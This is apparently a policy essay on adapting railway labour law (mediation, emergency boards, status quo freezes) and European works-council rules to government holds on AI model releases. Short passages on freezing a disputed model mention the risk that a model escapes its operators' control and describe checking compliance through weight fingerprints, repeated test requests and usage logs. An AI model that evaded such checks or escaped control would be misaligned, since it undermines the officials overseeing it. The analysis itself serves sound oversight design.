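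Mediation contributed little in that time. The NMB cancelled the sessions planned for January 2025, and when the parties met in May, the unions said neither side moved. In July the railway emailed new proposals about 75 minutes before a scheduled session. In August the NMB offered arbitration, which the railway accepted and all five unions refused. The NMB then released the parties from mediation, though the railway's negotiators had expected to keep talking.

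Either side could have resorted to self-help, such as a strike or lockout, on 18 September 2025. The unions instead asked for an emergency board, which started a two-board procedure that postponed that date by 240 days.

In October, Board 253 recommended a 4.5 per cent raise for the fourth year, because inflation had reduced the value of wages during the first three and other commuter railways were giving raises of 4 to 5 per cent. It rejected nearly all the work-rule changes, partly because the two sides had barely discussed them. The unions objected that 4.5 per cent would at best match inflation, and the railway objected that the board had ignored the pattern set by the railway's other contracts.

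The weeks after the report are the best test of whether a cooling-off period gets people talking, and in this case it did not. The railway asked for a meeting. The unions wanted new written proposals first, and in November they added that any offer must be worth at least as much as the board's recommendations. The railway refused that condition, and the two sides did not meet, according to the *Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 254* (2026). The unions treated the neutral recommendations as a minimum rather than the point of convergence they were meant to be, which left the railway with less reason to negotiate.

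Board 254 had to choose one side's entire final offer. On 16 March 2026 it chose the unions' offer, and the MTA rejected that choice. In a passage quoted by *Trains*, the board wrote that the railway's insistence on all its work-rule changes made its offer less reasonable than the unions', regardless of the raises.

| Stage | Unions' figure for the fourth-year raise | Railway's figure |
|---|---|---|
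| Mediation, September to November 2024 | 6.5% | 2%, with higher health contributions from new staff |
| Mediation, July 2025 | 6.5% | 3% and a new pay step for TCU, in return for work-rule changes; no fourth year for the other unions |
| Hearing before Board 253, October 2025 | 6.5% | No fourth year |
| Board 253's recommendation, October 2025 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Final offers to Board 254, February 2026 | 5% | 3%, with work-rule changes |
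| Settlement, May 2026 | 4.5% | 4.5% |

The unions walked out at 12:01 a.m. on Saturday 16 May, Newsday reported. It was the railway's first strike in more than thirty years. Officials announced a deal on the evening of Monday 18 May, and trains began returning on Tuesday. TCU's announcement is dated 17 May, probably by mistake. TCU/IAM (2026) also dated the bargaining round from 2022, when the workers last got a raise, but the first formal notices went out in May 2023.

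The MTA's board approved the contract on 24 June, with raises of 3, 3, 3.5 and 4.5 per cent (Vesey, 2026). Board 253 had recommended the same raises eight months earlier. Newsday reported that the workers made only modest concessions.

Supporters of the Act can point out that a neutral board arrived at the eventual terms, and that its process narrowed the gap over the fourth year. The unions came down from 6.5 per cent to 5 when they knew that Board 254 would choose one side's offer in full, which is how final-offer selection should work. But it took three days without trains to close the remaining gap, which seven months of waiting after Board 253's report had not done. On the Monday morning the sides were still about one percentage point apart, and the MTA's adviser had no confidence that a deal was close. The state comptroller's office had estimated that a strike could cost the region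 $61 million a day, a holiday weekend was approaching, and Governor Kathy Hochul was running for re-election. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Long Island Rail Road strike ends* (2026) describes how quickly the pressure built.

The railway had a financial reason to resist. The MTA bargains with more than 80 unions, and its chair, Janno Lieber, testified that each percentage point above the 2 per cent in its budget would cost about $150 million. That estimate assumes every other union would get the same raise, and Board 253 was unconvinced by this way of costing its recommendation. Still, the MTA was bargaining over a precedent as well as a contract, and waiting longer does not reduce what a precedent would cost.

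### New Jersey Transit and the freight railways

New Jersey Transit went through much the same process a year earlier. Its engineers struck for four days in May 2025, after almost five years of mediation and two emergency boards. The second board had reported on 20 January, according to the National Mediation Board's *Presidential Emergency Board No. 252 Issues a Report on New Jersey Transit* (2025).

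Other boards that had to choose a final offer also had discouraging results. Three sat in the early 1980s under a separate law, when the federal railway Conrail handed its commuter lines to state agencies. All three disputes ended in strikes, and the one around Philadelphia lasted about two months. Disputes that reach a second board are hard cases, since easier ones settle earlier. But the Long Island Rail Road and its unions went through two boards in 2013 and 2014 and settled without a strike.

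The second board may add little because both sides can predict its answer. Board 254 acknowledged that second boards have historically picked the offer closer to the first board's recommendation, so after October 2025 each side could guess who would win in March. Losing was embarrassing but bearable because the choice was not binding. *PEB 254 Report* (Livingood, 2026), a commentary on the dispute, offers a reason why the first board failed to persuade the railway. Earlier emergency boards had usually held the remaining unions to the terms that most of the workforce had accepted. Board 253 recommended a fourth year that no other union had negotiated, which seemed to Livingood to break with that practice. A neutral's opinion is less persuasive to the losing side when it departs from what neutrals said before.

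The national freight round was far larger and went far better. By 6 July 2026 twelve unions and about 30 railways had ratified contracts for more than 100,000 employees, with raises of 18.8 per cent over five years, according to the Association of American Railroads' *How Does Collective Bargaining Work in Freight Rail?*. The round apparently needed no emergency board, since Boards 251 to 254 all dealt with commuter railways and the association mentions no others. The NMB did mediate some freight agreements, including those between the train crews' union SMART-TD and two of the largest railways, BNSF and Union Pacific.

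Forced delay contributed little directly to this outcome. Several of the largest railways and their unions made local deals before the contracts opened to change on 1 November 2024. Dozens of these deals then set the pattern for national talks, according to *Mapping the Bargaining Landscape* (2025) by the NRLC, the carriers' bargaining organisation. The NCCC, the carriers' negotiating committee, announced that the national agreements with TCU and the carmen's union followed the same terms. Because these parties agreed early, they never reached the Act's later stages.

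The Act may still have helped indirectly. The negotiators all remembered the 2022 round, which went to Congress, and a procedure that unpleasant gives both sides a reason to settle before it starts. AI companies reacted similarly to the export controls on Fable in June by consulting officials more carefully before launches. In both cases, people feared losing control of the outcome. A mild 95-day hold with a guaranteed release at the end would create less of that fear.

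### Who gains from the wait

Herbert Northrup, an emeritus professor of management who had chaired the Philadelphia board, wanted Congress to consider ending the system. In *The Railway Labor Act: Time for Repeal?*, Northrup (1990) argued that the Act had made disputes harder to resolve and that its procedures damaged the industries it governed by restricting change. He also thought that officials administered it with a bias that a wider public would not have tolerated. He criticised the two-board procedure for lengthening an already elaborate process. The 1981 law that created this procedure passed Congress without discussion.

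A procedure can obstruct agreement through what labour economists call the chilling effect. Negotiators who expect a neutral party to propose a compromise hold back concessions, because anything they give away early becomes the starting point for that proposal. The Long Island dispute contains a fairly clear example. The railway offered raises for a fourth year in mediation, then argued before Board 253 against having a fourth year at all. Its adviser explained that it had made the earlier offers only because the NMB had pressed for them.

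Northrup's point about competition matters most for AI. Congress wrote the Act for railways whose prices and routes the government regulated. After deregulation, a carrier that had to keep outdated terms while it waited could lose business to its rivals, yet the NMB kept administering the Act as before. AI developers compete at least as intensely as airlines, and their products become outdated much faster.

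Unions have also complained about delay by employers. *Airlines Claim Poverty After Years of Record Profits; Bush Backs Management*, an article in Labor Notes, a magazine for union activists, accused airlines of dragging out talks through seven years of record profits until a downturn let them plead poverty. Tens of thousands of employees were working under old contracts at the time, including 9,800 mechanics, cleaners and custodians at Northwest Airlines.

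Northrup and the unions can both be right, because delay favours whichever side prefers the existing terms, and that varies by issue. On Long Island, the workers waited three years for a raise while the railway waited just as long for changes to the work rules.

The Act's defenders reply that the existing contract protects everyone in the meantime, since pay and benefits continue until the parties agree on new ones. The Association of American Railroads credits the process with keeping freight moving and notes that most national freight negotiations end in voluntary agreements. A more specific answer to the unions' complaint is that negotiators usually backdate raises to the start of the round. Railway Age pointed out that this practice allows the NMB to keep the parties in negotiations indefinitely. Most of the Long Island workers' new money came as back pay.

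Backdating is a good but incomplete answer. The parties have to negotiate it, and it may not cover everyone. The railway's final offer to Board 254 covered current employees and those who had retired, died or returned after a dismissal, but it covered people who had resigned only if they had a right to a pension. Inflation also reduces the value of back pay before it arrives. Nobody can backdate a work rule, so the railway will never recover the efficiencies it wanted in 2023.

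Like a railway waiting to change its work rules, a developer that has to hold back a model cannot recover what it loses during the delay. It cannot sell last month's access to the model, and no settlement would restore the customers who chose a competitor in the meantime. Unions can tolerate the Railway Labor Act's long mediation partly because back pay makes up for much of the wait. An AI procedure without similar compensation needs to be much shorter to be as fair.

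### Comparing laws and running experiments

A better test than the NMB's success rate would compare places that require mediation and waiting with places that do not. Canada allows this comparison because its provinces have their own labour laws and have changed them at different times. *The Effect of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strikes and Wages* (Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy, 1999) uses data on large private-sector contract negotiations from January 1967 to March 1993 to estimate how strikes and wages differed under different rules, including laws that require conciliation, a form of government mediation, before a legal strike.

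They concluded that conciliation policies were largely ineffective in reducing the costs of strikes. By contrast, where a province banned employers from replacing strikers, wages were significantly higher and strikes were longer and more frequent. Provisions that let the parties reopen a contract during its term seemed to benefit both unions and employers, because they reduced the cost of negotiating without consistently favouring either side.

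The Canadian evidence is the most direct available, and it is unfavourable to required mediation. It calls for some caution because provinces may adopt conciliation laws when they expect trouble, which would make the laws look less effective than they are. Canadian conciliation also differs from mediation under the US Railway Labor Act, where the National Mediation Board can keep the parties waiting for years. But a proposal for AI releases with 21 days of mediation and a fixed end is arguably closer to the Canadian laws than to the American one.

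The study's results fit a theory in which strikes happen because each side has private information. A union does not know how much an employer can afford, and the employer has a strong incentive to understate it. An employer that endures a costly strike shows that it was telling the truth. On this theory, a waiting period without a strike does little good, because a party that loses nothing by waiting reveals nothing. A mediator can help only by getting the information out with smaller losses than a strike would cause.

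Laboratory experiments have tested a different reason for delay, that it lets tempers cool. Most use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the other rejects it, neither gets anything. Anyone who cared only about money would accept even a small share, but many people reject low offers that they consider unfair.

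Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let Me Sleep on It*, made some players wait about ten minutes before responding to an offer. These players accepted between 60 and 80 per cent of low offers, compared with fewer than 20 per cent among players who responded without the delay.

Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2015) got a more mixed result in *Cooling Off in Negotiations*, a large online experiment with a 24-hour cooling-off period. Some participants divided cash, while others divided tickets for a lottery with several large prizes, meant to imitate a high-stakes negotiation. Before the wait, players with lottery tickets rejected fewer unfair offers than players with cash. The wait further reduced rejections among players with lottery tickets but had no effect on players with cash.

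These results give some support to Justice Black's argument that delay lets tempers cool, but only when somebody is about to refuse a final offer in anger. The players were not representing a union or a company, and they could not make counteroffers. Both experiments also counted acceptance as success, but when a wait leads people to accept an offer they had found insulting, the person who made the offer benefits, which is close to what the airline unions complained about.

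The pauses that worked lasted between ten minutes and a day. Professional negotiators who have exchanged letters for two years have had time to calm down, so another 60 days is unlikely to calm them further. A short pause would have been more useful on 12 June 2026, when officials went from phone calls with Anthropic to a legal order within hours. If they had suspended Fable for two days and used the time to share their evidence, both sides might have made better decisions.

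### Conditions that AI releases share

Bargaining under the Railway Labor Act works best when both sides lose something if it fails. During an AI hold, the developer loses sales from the first day, but the agency loses nothing until the end date approaches. The agency may therefore have no strong reason to compromise before the final days, much as the Long Island parties waited until trains had stopped. A mediator should expect most concessions in those final days and keep time free to negotiate them.

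Disputes about money are easy to compromise on because the parties can pick a figure between their positions, such as 4.5 per cent when they are at 3 and 5. Disputes about the terms of a release only partly allow this. The parties can limit who gets access, tighten a filter or move a date, as they did in 2026. But if they disagree about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, there may be no sensible midpoint.

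Precedent could be as much of an obstacle for AI as it was for the MTA. Officials will expect a developer to accept for its next model whatever it accepted for the last one, and they will probably expect the same of its competitors. If an agency lets one questionable safeguard through, every other company will ask for the same treatment. Small disagreements may therefore be surprisingly hard to settle. On the other hand, precedent helped the freight railways, because a few early deals gave everyone else a template. With so few frontier developers, a template could form quickly once two or three of them had agreed on safeguards that officials trusted.

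The parties to an AI dispute have one advantage over those in a wage dispute: they can test many of the facts they disagree about. Board 253 could not have run an experiment to find out whether a fourth-year raise broke the railway's bargaining pattern. Independent experts can check in days whether a jailbreak works, how much it adds to what other models already allow, and whether a new filter stops it. If bargaining fails because each side has information that the other doubts, testing is a far cheaper way to confirm or refute it than a strike or a long wait. This is the strongest reason to think an AI procedure could do better than Canadian conciliation did, and that advantage depends much more on the board's access to the models than on the length of the pause.

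The Canadian finding on reopened contracts suggests that a mediator could also help the parties agree on a first release while leaving some questions for later. They could start with a limited group of customers, name the test results that would justify wider access, and set a date to revisit the terms. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 was a rough version of this, but without a set date.

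## Whether the status quo can be held while a technology is in dispute

Independent experts can settle an argument about a model only if the model, its safeguards and its list of users stay roughly the same until the experts finish testing. The Railway Labor Act does not define precisely which conditions its status quo obligation covers. The Supreme Court has read the obligation broadly in one case and given employers a way around it in another.

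### Which conditions are frozen

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Detroit & Toledo Shore Line Railroad Co. v. United Transportation Union* (1969) concerned where train crews reported for work. For many years they had all started and finished at Lang Yard in Toledo, Ohio. When the railway needed them further north, it paid for their transport and overtime. In 1961 it announced that some crews would have to report at Trenton, Michigan, about 35 miles up the line. It later dropped the plan, but revived it after an arbitration board ruled in 1965 that the contract did not prohibit such assignments. The union gave formal notice that it wanted the contract changed to forbid them. The railway posted the Trenton assignments while the National Mediation Board was still mediating.

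The railway argued that the Act froze only the terms in the contract, which didn't mention reporting points. The NMB had taken the same view in several annual reports. Justice Black rejected this view and held that both sides must preserve the "actual, objective working conditions" out of which the dispute arose, whether or not the contract covers them. Employers and unions often leave out of a contract the conditions that neither of them objects to. If the freeze covered only written terms, a railway could change those conditions as soon as the union asked to write them down.

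On Black's account, an unwritten practice counts as part of the status quo if employees have known about and accepted it for long enough that it has become part of the job. If crews had knowingly accepted reporting to Trenton for years, the railway could have kept sending them there during the dispute.

Justice Harlan agreed that the Act can freeze an unwritten practice, but he thought Black's test too mechanical. A current practice may be a stopgap that one side has never accepted, and he doubted that Congress meant to let the other side bind it to that practice by serving a notice. He would have asked whether the parties' dealings as a whole implied an understanding about the practice. His worry also applies to AI, where the disputed practice may be a few days old.

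### Who has to wait

Twenty years later, the employer won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Consolidated Rail Corporation v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Conrail had always required medical examinations, which included urine tests for blood sugar and, if the doctor suspected drug use, for drugs. In February 1987 it added drug screening to all periodic and return-from-leave examinations. The unions said this was a new working condition that Conrail had to bargain over.

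The court ruled seven to two that the dispute was minor. Justice Blackmun wrote that an employer may make a change immediately if its contract "arguably" allows it, and an arbitrator can decide later whether the contract really did. The contract includes unwritten terms that a judge can infer from past practice. The employer's claim only has to be made in good faith and not be frivolous. The court had never recognised a general duty on employers to preserve the status quo during a minor dispute, and Blackmun declined to create one.

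The unions had proposed a compromise: the arbitrator would still decide, but the employer would wait for the ruling. Blackmun thought this would penalise contracts written to leave managers some discretion, and would make judges decide which changes were important enough to delay. The unions had already conceded that an employer could open a locker room 15 minutes later than usual without arbitration first. Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought drug screening was plainly different from a blood sugar test, because a positive result could cost an employee the job.

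Past practice can therefore support freezing a long-settled condition, or allowing another change where the employer has a long history of making such changes unilaterally. Elliott (1998), in *The Shore Line Status Quo Requirement*, argued that decisions after 1969 had weakened Black's ruling and undermined one of the Act's main purposes.

BNSF benefited from the 1989 rule in 2022. It had been negotiating attendance standards with two unions for more than two years, after formal notices under the Act, and on 1 February it imposed its own policy. Each employee began with 30 points, lost points for various absences, and could earn four back by being available for 14 days. An employee who ran out of points faced a 10-day suspension the first time, a 20-day suspension the second and dismissal the third. The unions said they would strike.

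In *BNSF Railway Company v. SMART-TD* (2022), Judge Mark Pittman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas barred the strike and refused to suspend BNSF's attendance policy, though he called it harsh. He found that BNSF and its predecessors had set attendance rules by themselves for at least twenty years and could arguably do so again, which made the dispute minor. The years of negotiation did not help the unions, because a formal notice does not turn a minor dispute into a major one. If he had called the dispute major, the old rules would have stayed in place and BNSF would have had to wait.

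The unions chose arbitration over an appeal that could have taken another one to two years (SMART-TD, 2022). BNSF softened the policy in May after employees complained, but officials at two unions said the changes fell far short (Stephens, 2022, *BNSF modifies controversial train crew attendance policy*).

In 2013 Kansas City Southern told its unions that it would install cameras facing the crew in every locomotive cab and would not bargain over them. The unions had already accepted cameras in rail yards and crew vans and the recording of some phone calls. In *Kansas City Southern Railway Co v. Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers & Trainmen* (2013), Judge Elizabeth Foote of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana found it at least arguable that they had thereby agreed to the monitoring that safety required. She let the railway use the cameras during arbitration. The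 unions cited studies linking constant monitoring to stress, but she considered that harm speculative and noted that an arbitrator could still rule against the cameras and that affected employees could seek money.

An AI law should not copy the "arguably justified" test for releases. Almost any new model is arguably an improved version of one already on sale, so a developer could nearly always act first. The railway rule is tolerable largely because an arbitrator can usually compensate employees afterwards, as Blackmun pointed out. A developer cannot compensate every victim of a cyberattack, many of whom will have had no dealings with the developer. The developer should have to wait for the ruling before making changes that are hard to reverse, which is what the unions proposed in 1989.

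### Firemen on diesel locomotives

Firemen tended the fire on steam locomotives. A 1937 national agreement also placed them on diesel locomotives, which had no fire. On 2 November 1959, the railways gave notice that they wanted to remove firemen from freight and yard diesels and change many other work rules. The unions replied with their own demands in September 1960.

Both sides agreed that ordinary bargaining was unsuited to so large a subject and submitted it to a presidential commission of five union members, five railway members and five members of the public. The commission spent more than 13 months on the dispute, held 96 days of public hearings and produced 15,306 pages of transcript (Emergency Board No. 154, 1963). In February 1962 its public members recommended phasing out most of the disputed jobs. The railways reluctantly accepted the report in general, but the union members dissented.

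More talks and mediation failed, and in April 1963 President Kennedy appointed Board 154. A national stoppage would have halted traffic on 92 per cent of the country's railway mileage. The board found the sides closer than they seemed from their slogans. The railways accepted that somebody had to watch the left side of the track, pass signals to the engineer and notice engine faults, but thought the rest of the crew could do it. The firemen had implied that a significant number of jobs on daylight yard and branch-line trains could be cut.

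Emergency Board No. 154 proposed settling the question job by job:

- when a fireman's post fell vacant and filling it would mean hiring someone new, the railway could give notice that it would leave the post empty
- the union would have five days to protest, and would have to show that the change endangered safety or overburdened the other crew members
- if the two sides had not agreed within 15 days of the notice, a special procedure would decide within another 15
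- the post would stay empty in the meantime

Under this plan, the railway's change would take effect provisionally, and the union would have to prove that it was dangerous. But nobody would lose a job because a post was left empty, and firemen with at least ten years' service could stay. To avoid an excessive number of protests, the board suggested choosing test cases whose outcomes would apply to all similar jobs.

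By 16 August both parties had accepted binding arbitration in principle, the unions with reservations, but they could not agree on its terms. On 28 August, with a strike hours away, Congress imposed arbitration. It had never done that before to stop a national railway strike, according to Emergency Board No. 177's *PEB 177 Report*.

The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 88-108* (1963) banned strikes, lockouts and one-sided changes in a railroad dispute over whether trains needed firemen and how large the rest of the crew should be. It also ordered anyone who had already made such a change to restore the earlier conditions. A board of seven, with two members from each side and three neutrals, would decide both questions. It had 90 days to make an award, which would take effect 60 days later and last no more than two years unless the parties agreed otherwise. The parties had to resume bargaining over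 everything else.

The arbitrators issued their award on 26 November 1963. They set out procedures for reducing the number of firemen's jobs and sent the question of crew size back to the parties (National Mediation Board, *1964 Annual Report*, 1964). They concluded that about nine in ten firemen on freight and yard diesels were unnecessary, but they protected many existing firemen from immediate dismissal. The firemen's union represented about 27,800 employees on the largest railways, according to Emergency Board No. 164's *PEB 164 Report*, though some worked on passenger trains or in other jobs that the award did not cover. Holtzoff (1964) heard two lawsuits to overturn the award and upheld it.

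The award could not take effect until 25 January 1964, more than four years after the railways' first notice, and it only interrupted the dispute. After the two years ran out, Leventhal, the judge from the National Airlines case, dealt with a batch of appeals over the same work rules. The firemen's question later went to Board 177, and the two sides did not settle it by agreement until 1972.

The freeze was easy to police because anyone could count the people in a cab. A railway that broke it could put the fireman back on the next train. Diesel technology also changed slowly enough that the arbitrators in 1963 were still answering the question the railways had asked in 1959. However, the railways spent those four years paying for jobs that the arbitrators found mostly unnecessary, which gave the men who held them time to retire or find other work.

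### Eighty days at the West Coast ports

Most private American industries fall outside the Railway Labor Act, so their employers and unions don't have to wait for a mediator to release them before a strike or lockout. But the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 lets a court order work to continue in an emergency. If the president believes that a strike or lockout across a large part of an industry would endanger national health or safety, the president can appoint a board of inquiry, which reports the facts but may not recommend terms. The attorney general can then ask a federal court for an injunction against the stoppage, and federal mediators help the two sides bargain.

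If the two sides have not settled after 60 days, the board reports again and includes the employer's last offer. The National Labor Relations Board then has 15 days to hold a secret ballot of the workers on that offer and five more to certify the result. After these 80 days, the court must lift the injunction and the stoppage can resume.

In 2002, George W. Bush became the first president in 24 years to use this power. The Pacific Maritime Association, which represented shipping lines and terminal operators, wanted scanners and electronic records to replace the clerks who retyped cargo information. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union was willing to accept the technology but wanted its members to do the work the new systems created. Their contract expired on 1 July. In late September, the employers accused the union of a deliberate slowdown and locked out about 10,500 workers at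 29 ports.

The lockout had lasted about ten days when a federal judge ordered the ports to reopen on 8 October. Work resumed under the terms of the old contract, but the parties argued over what pace of work was normal. The employers complained that crews were still working slowly. The union blamed congestion from the lockout and its members' concern for safety, and a crowded dock can produce much the same productivity figures as a deliberate slowdown.

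The two sides agreed on the technology on 1 November and on a six-year contract later that month, about halfway through the 80 days. The employers could bring in the new systems, which would remove a few hundred clerks' jobs. In return, the existing clerks were guaranteed work, the union kept some of the remaining jobs, and its members got much larger pensions.

This is better evidence for a fixed pause than anything in the Long Island dispute, because the parties settled a quarrel over technology well before the deadline. But the injunction may not be the main reason they settled. Both sides had already learned from the lockout how damaging a stoppage would be, and the employers could share the expected savings from the technology with the workers it displaced. A developer in a release dispute has no equivalent payment to offer an agency worried about cyberattacks, so it has to reduce the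 danger.

### Fable on or Fable off

In the railway and port disputes, everyone knew what the old arrangement was. The status quo was less clear for Fable, which had been public for only three days when the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to withdraw it in June 2026. An order to preserve the status quo would have kept Fable unavailable to the public if issued on 8 June or 13 June, but available if issued on 11 June.

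The railway cases would not have settled the matter. Black's test favours treating "off" as the status quo, since three days is too short for a practice to become established. Harlan's would depend on whether the company and the government had an understanding about the launch, and they gave conflicting accounts of that. The 1963 law required the parties to reverse any one-sided change they had already made, which would take Fable offline if the change was the launch, or restore it if the change was the Commerce Department's letter.

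A statute should therefore specify whether the baseline is "on" or "off" instead of leaving the parties to argue about it in mediation. The notice in the illustrative AI procedure could determine which applies. If a developer gave proper notice and nobody objected in time, the baseline would be "on", and an agency that later wanted the model withdrawn would have to use the emergency suspension. If the developer skipped the notice or misdescribed the model, the baseline would be "off".

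Suspending a model need not leave customers without service. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) reports that Fable already passed some of the requests its filters caught to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. During a suspension, customers could send every request to the older model, though they would lose whatever only Fable could do.

### Five kinds of AI freeze

The word "release" covers situations that need different rules. The table sets out a workable definition for each.

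| Situation | What the freeze should require | Who gains from it | Can outsiders detect a breach? | Can anyone undo a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model | No new users; existing partners keep access | The agency and competing developers | A public launch, immediately; private access, only through records | Partly, by cutting off access |
| Model already in public use | It stays available unless the agency suspends it | The developer and its customers | Yes, within hours | Yes, but not the harm or losses in the meantime |
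| Routine updates | Repairs continue; increases in the disputed ability wait | The agency, and customers who rely on stable behaviour | Partly, by repeated testing | Usually, if the developer keeps the old version |
| Developer's internal use during a hold | Testing and repair continue; other uses depend on the danger | Competitors, if the freeze stops research | Only with logs, inspectors or insiders | No, if the model has already sped up other research |
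| Open weights | No publication until the hold ends | The agency and companies selling closed models | Yes, immediately | No |

An unreleased model is the easiest to freeze, but some people outside the company usually have it already. When officials objected to wider access to Mythos Preview in April, dozens of organisations were already using it, and a sensible freeze would have let them continue. If the objecting agency is one of the users, it has less reason to settle, because it keeps the model while others wait. Congress could restrict that agency to testing during the hold, but this would be a bad trade-off if its staff were using the model to repair vulnerable systems.

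When a model is already in public use, leaving it on strengthens the developer's position each day, because more customers come to depend on it. Turning it off harms people who are not part of the mediation. A developer can at least technically switch off a model that runs on its own computers, and some European courts have ordered employers to suspend AI tools in the workplace. But switching a model off does not recover the code or attack plans that users have already obtained.

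Updates pose the locker-room problem from the Conrail case. Developers often adjust a model's filters and instructions, and few of these changes deserve a hearing. A freeze on all updates would be dangerous, since it would have stopped Anthropic from deploying the filter that helped end the Fable dispute. The developer should be free to fix faults and tighten safeguards, but should have to wait before making changes that could increase the disputed ability. When it is unclear which kind of change an update is, the board could borrow the 1963 idea of test cases and let one decision cover all similar updates.

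The experts also need a fixed version of the system to test. The developer could deposit a copy of the model and its safeguards with the mediation office on the day of the objection, then continue repairing the live version. The office could record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. Comparing fingerprints would reveal a substituted model if inspectors could check the one running. It would not detect changes to filters or instructions outside the file, so testers would also need to repeat the same set of requests at intervals. Their results would vary a little even without a breach, and the developer and the agency could argue over small differences, as the employers and the union did at the ports.

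The hardest question is whether a freeze should cover the developer's internal use of the model. A developer that can still use the model to write code or design its successor loses much less by waiting, so the freeze is easier to tolerate. Allowing internal use is a reasonable concession when the danger is something like public misuse by hackers. It makes no sense when the agency fears that the model will escape its operators' control or dangerously accelerate AI research, because those dangers arise inside the company. In those cases the freeze should allow only testing and repair, under agreed security.

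Outsiders would find it hard to check a restriction on how a developer uses a disputed model. The evidence would be in the company's own records, so the developer would have to log who used the model and for what, and let inspectors compare the logs with the computing power the model consumed. Even a proven breach might have no remedy, because nobody can remove what researchers learned from the model or reliably trace its contribution to the next one.

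Open weights need the strictest rule before publication because no rule is effective afterwards. Forrest points out that orders issued after a release will not always work, particularly for open-source models. A hosting site can delete its own copy, but not the copies people have already downloaded. The freeze may hold up researchers and small companies that want the weights so they can run and study a model without depending on its developer. Even so, weeks of delay are easier to justify for open weights than for a model the developer can switch off.

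The penalty would have to be large enough to deter the breach. The seven-day warning in S.5061 would not help here, because a developer cannot withdraw weights it has already published.

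## Workplaces where an AI deployment can already be paused

American railways can often switch on a new camera or attendance system while an arbitrator considers the union's objection. Employers in Germany, France and Canada more often have to wait. German staff representatives can block software that can monitor employees, French judges have ordered several companies to suspend AI tools, and some Canadian employers must give 120 days' notice of a technological change. Legislators wrote these rules for older technology, but the rules are the closest existing equivalents of a Railway Labor Act for AI.

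### Germany: no software without agreement

Employees of a German workplace can elect a works council to represent them. The council is separate from the unions and may not organise strikes, but on certain subjects the employer may not act without its agreement, a right called co-determination. These subjects, listed in Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, include the introduction and use of technical devices for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Most office software records who did what and when, so the right covers a good deal of workplace AI.

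The employer must tell the council what it plans to introduce. The council can then bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense. The council normally has to show that it needs one, but since 2021 the Act has presumed the need whenever a council must assess AI. The two sides still have to agree on the expert and the cost.

Next, the employer and the council must negotiate. A court ruled, in a decision published by the Bavarian state's legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2021), that it would not help a side that goes straight to conciliation unless the other side has refused to talk or serious negotiations have failed. If the employer switches the software on without agreement, the council can ask a labour court for an injunction, including an interim one if the matter is urgent. The judge considers only whether the employer needed the council's agreement and went ahead without it, not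 whether the software is a good idea.

When talks fail, either side can call for a conciliation board. The two sides form the board for that dispute by naming their own members and agreeing on an impartial chair, as the legal publisher Haufe explains. Each side has the same number of members. If the sides cannot agree on a chair, the labour court appoints one. The members first vote without the chair. If they tie, they discuss the matter again and the chair joins the second vote. The board's decision binds both sides as if they had signed it, and the courts can overturn it only on limited grounds.

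A board can also approve software with conditions. It might allow an AI assistant but forbid managers from using its logs in appraisals, or require the employer to delete the logs after a month.

The German procedure therefore ends in a decision, whereas the RLA's ends with the union free to strike and the employer free to impose terms. A council or employer that knows its arguments are weak has some reason to settle before a neutral chair hears them. The drawback is that an outsider may end up deciding how part of the business is run.

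### How long a German pause lasts

The Act requires a board to start work without delay but sets no deadline, and systematic figures on how long boards take or what they cost are hard to find. The employers' federation BDA (2021) complained that the procedure can delay necessary changes, raise costs and make an emergency worse, and asked for faster procedures and limits on costs. It also accepted that employers and councils cooperate in the great majority of cases.

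The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, a foundation with close links to the unions, describes the same costs as a bargaining advantage. Its guide for works councils points out that a council with a co-determination right can negotiate harder because it can threaten the employer with expensive board proceedings. The pressure falls mostly on the employer, who pays for the board.

Most conflicts seem to end before anyone calls a board. Six in ten personnel managers said their company had settled its conflicts of the past two years internally, according to a survey reported by iwd, the magazine of an employer-funded economic institute. This is weak evidence that the power to force a board encourages settlement, because the figure was the same in companies that had other forms of staff representation instead of a works council. The survey also covered conflicts of every kind, most of which presumably had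 nothing to do with software.

### ChatGPT in Hamburg

A works council at a medical technology manufacturer tested how far the monitoring rule applies. The company let employees use ChatGPT and similar tools at work through private accounts that they paid for themselves, and it put guidelines on its intranet. The council sought an interim injunction to prohibit the use of these tools and make the company take the guidelines down, according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024).

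On 16 January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court refused the works council's request. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the court saw no risk of surveillance because employees used ChatGPT voluntarily and only through a browser. The court also rejected the council's arguments under the parts of section 87 on employees' conduct and health protection. Employment Law Worldview describes the ruling as one of the first court decisions on AI and works councils.

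ChatGPT stayed in use. The council would have had a much stronger case against the same model if the company had bought the accounts itself and its managers could read the logs. A right to prevent surveillance can be used to stop a harmless tool that keeps records, but may not cover a more disruptive one that doesn't.

### France: a short consultation that employers tried to avoid

French law covers more kinds of AI but gives staff less power over them. *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), by the law firm Flichy Grangé, says that a company with at least 50 employees must consult its works council before introducing new technology and may not go ahead during the consultation. The council's opinion is advisory. A legal commentary on Mondaq puts the likely delay at one month, or two if the council appoints an expert.

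An employer that consulted promptly would lose little time. The disputes that reached court took much longer, mainly because employers insisted they did not have to consult.

In January 2024, a company told its works council about several new AI applications, then turned down repeated requests for a consultation. The council sued in June, and the company opened a consultation in September, but employees were already using the tools by then, so the council went back to court in November. On 14 February 2025, a judge in Nanterre, near Paris, suspended the tools until the consultation ended. The law firm CMS gives this chronology in *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*. If the company had consulted its council at the start, it could have finished by the end of March 2024, more than ten months before the judge suspended the tools.

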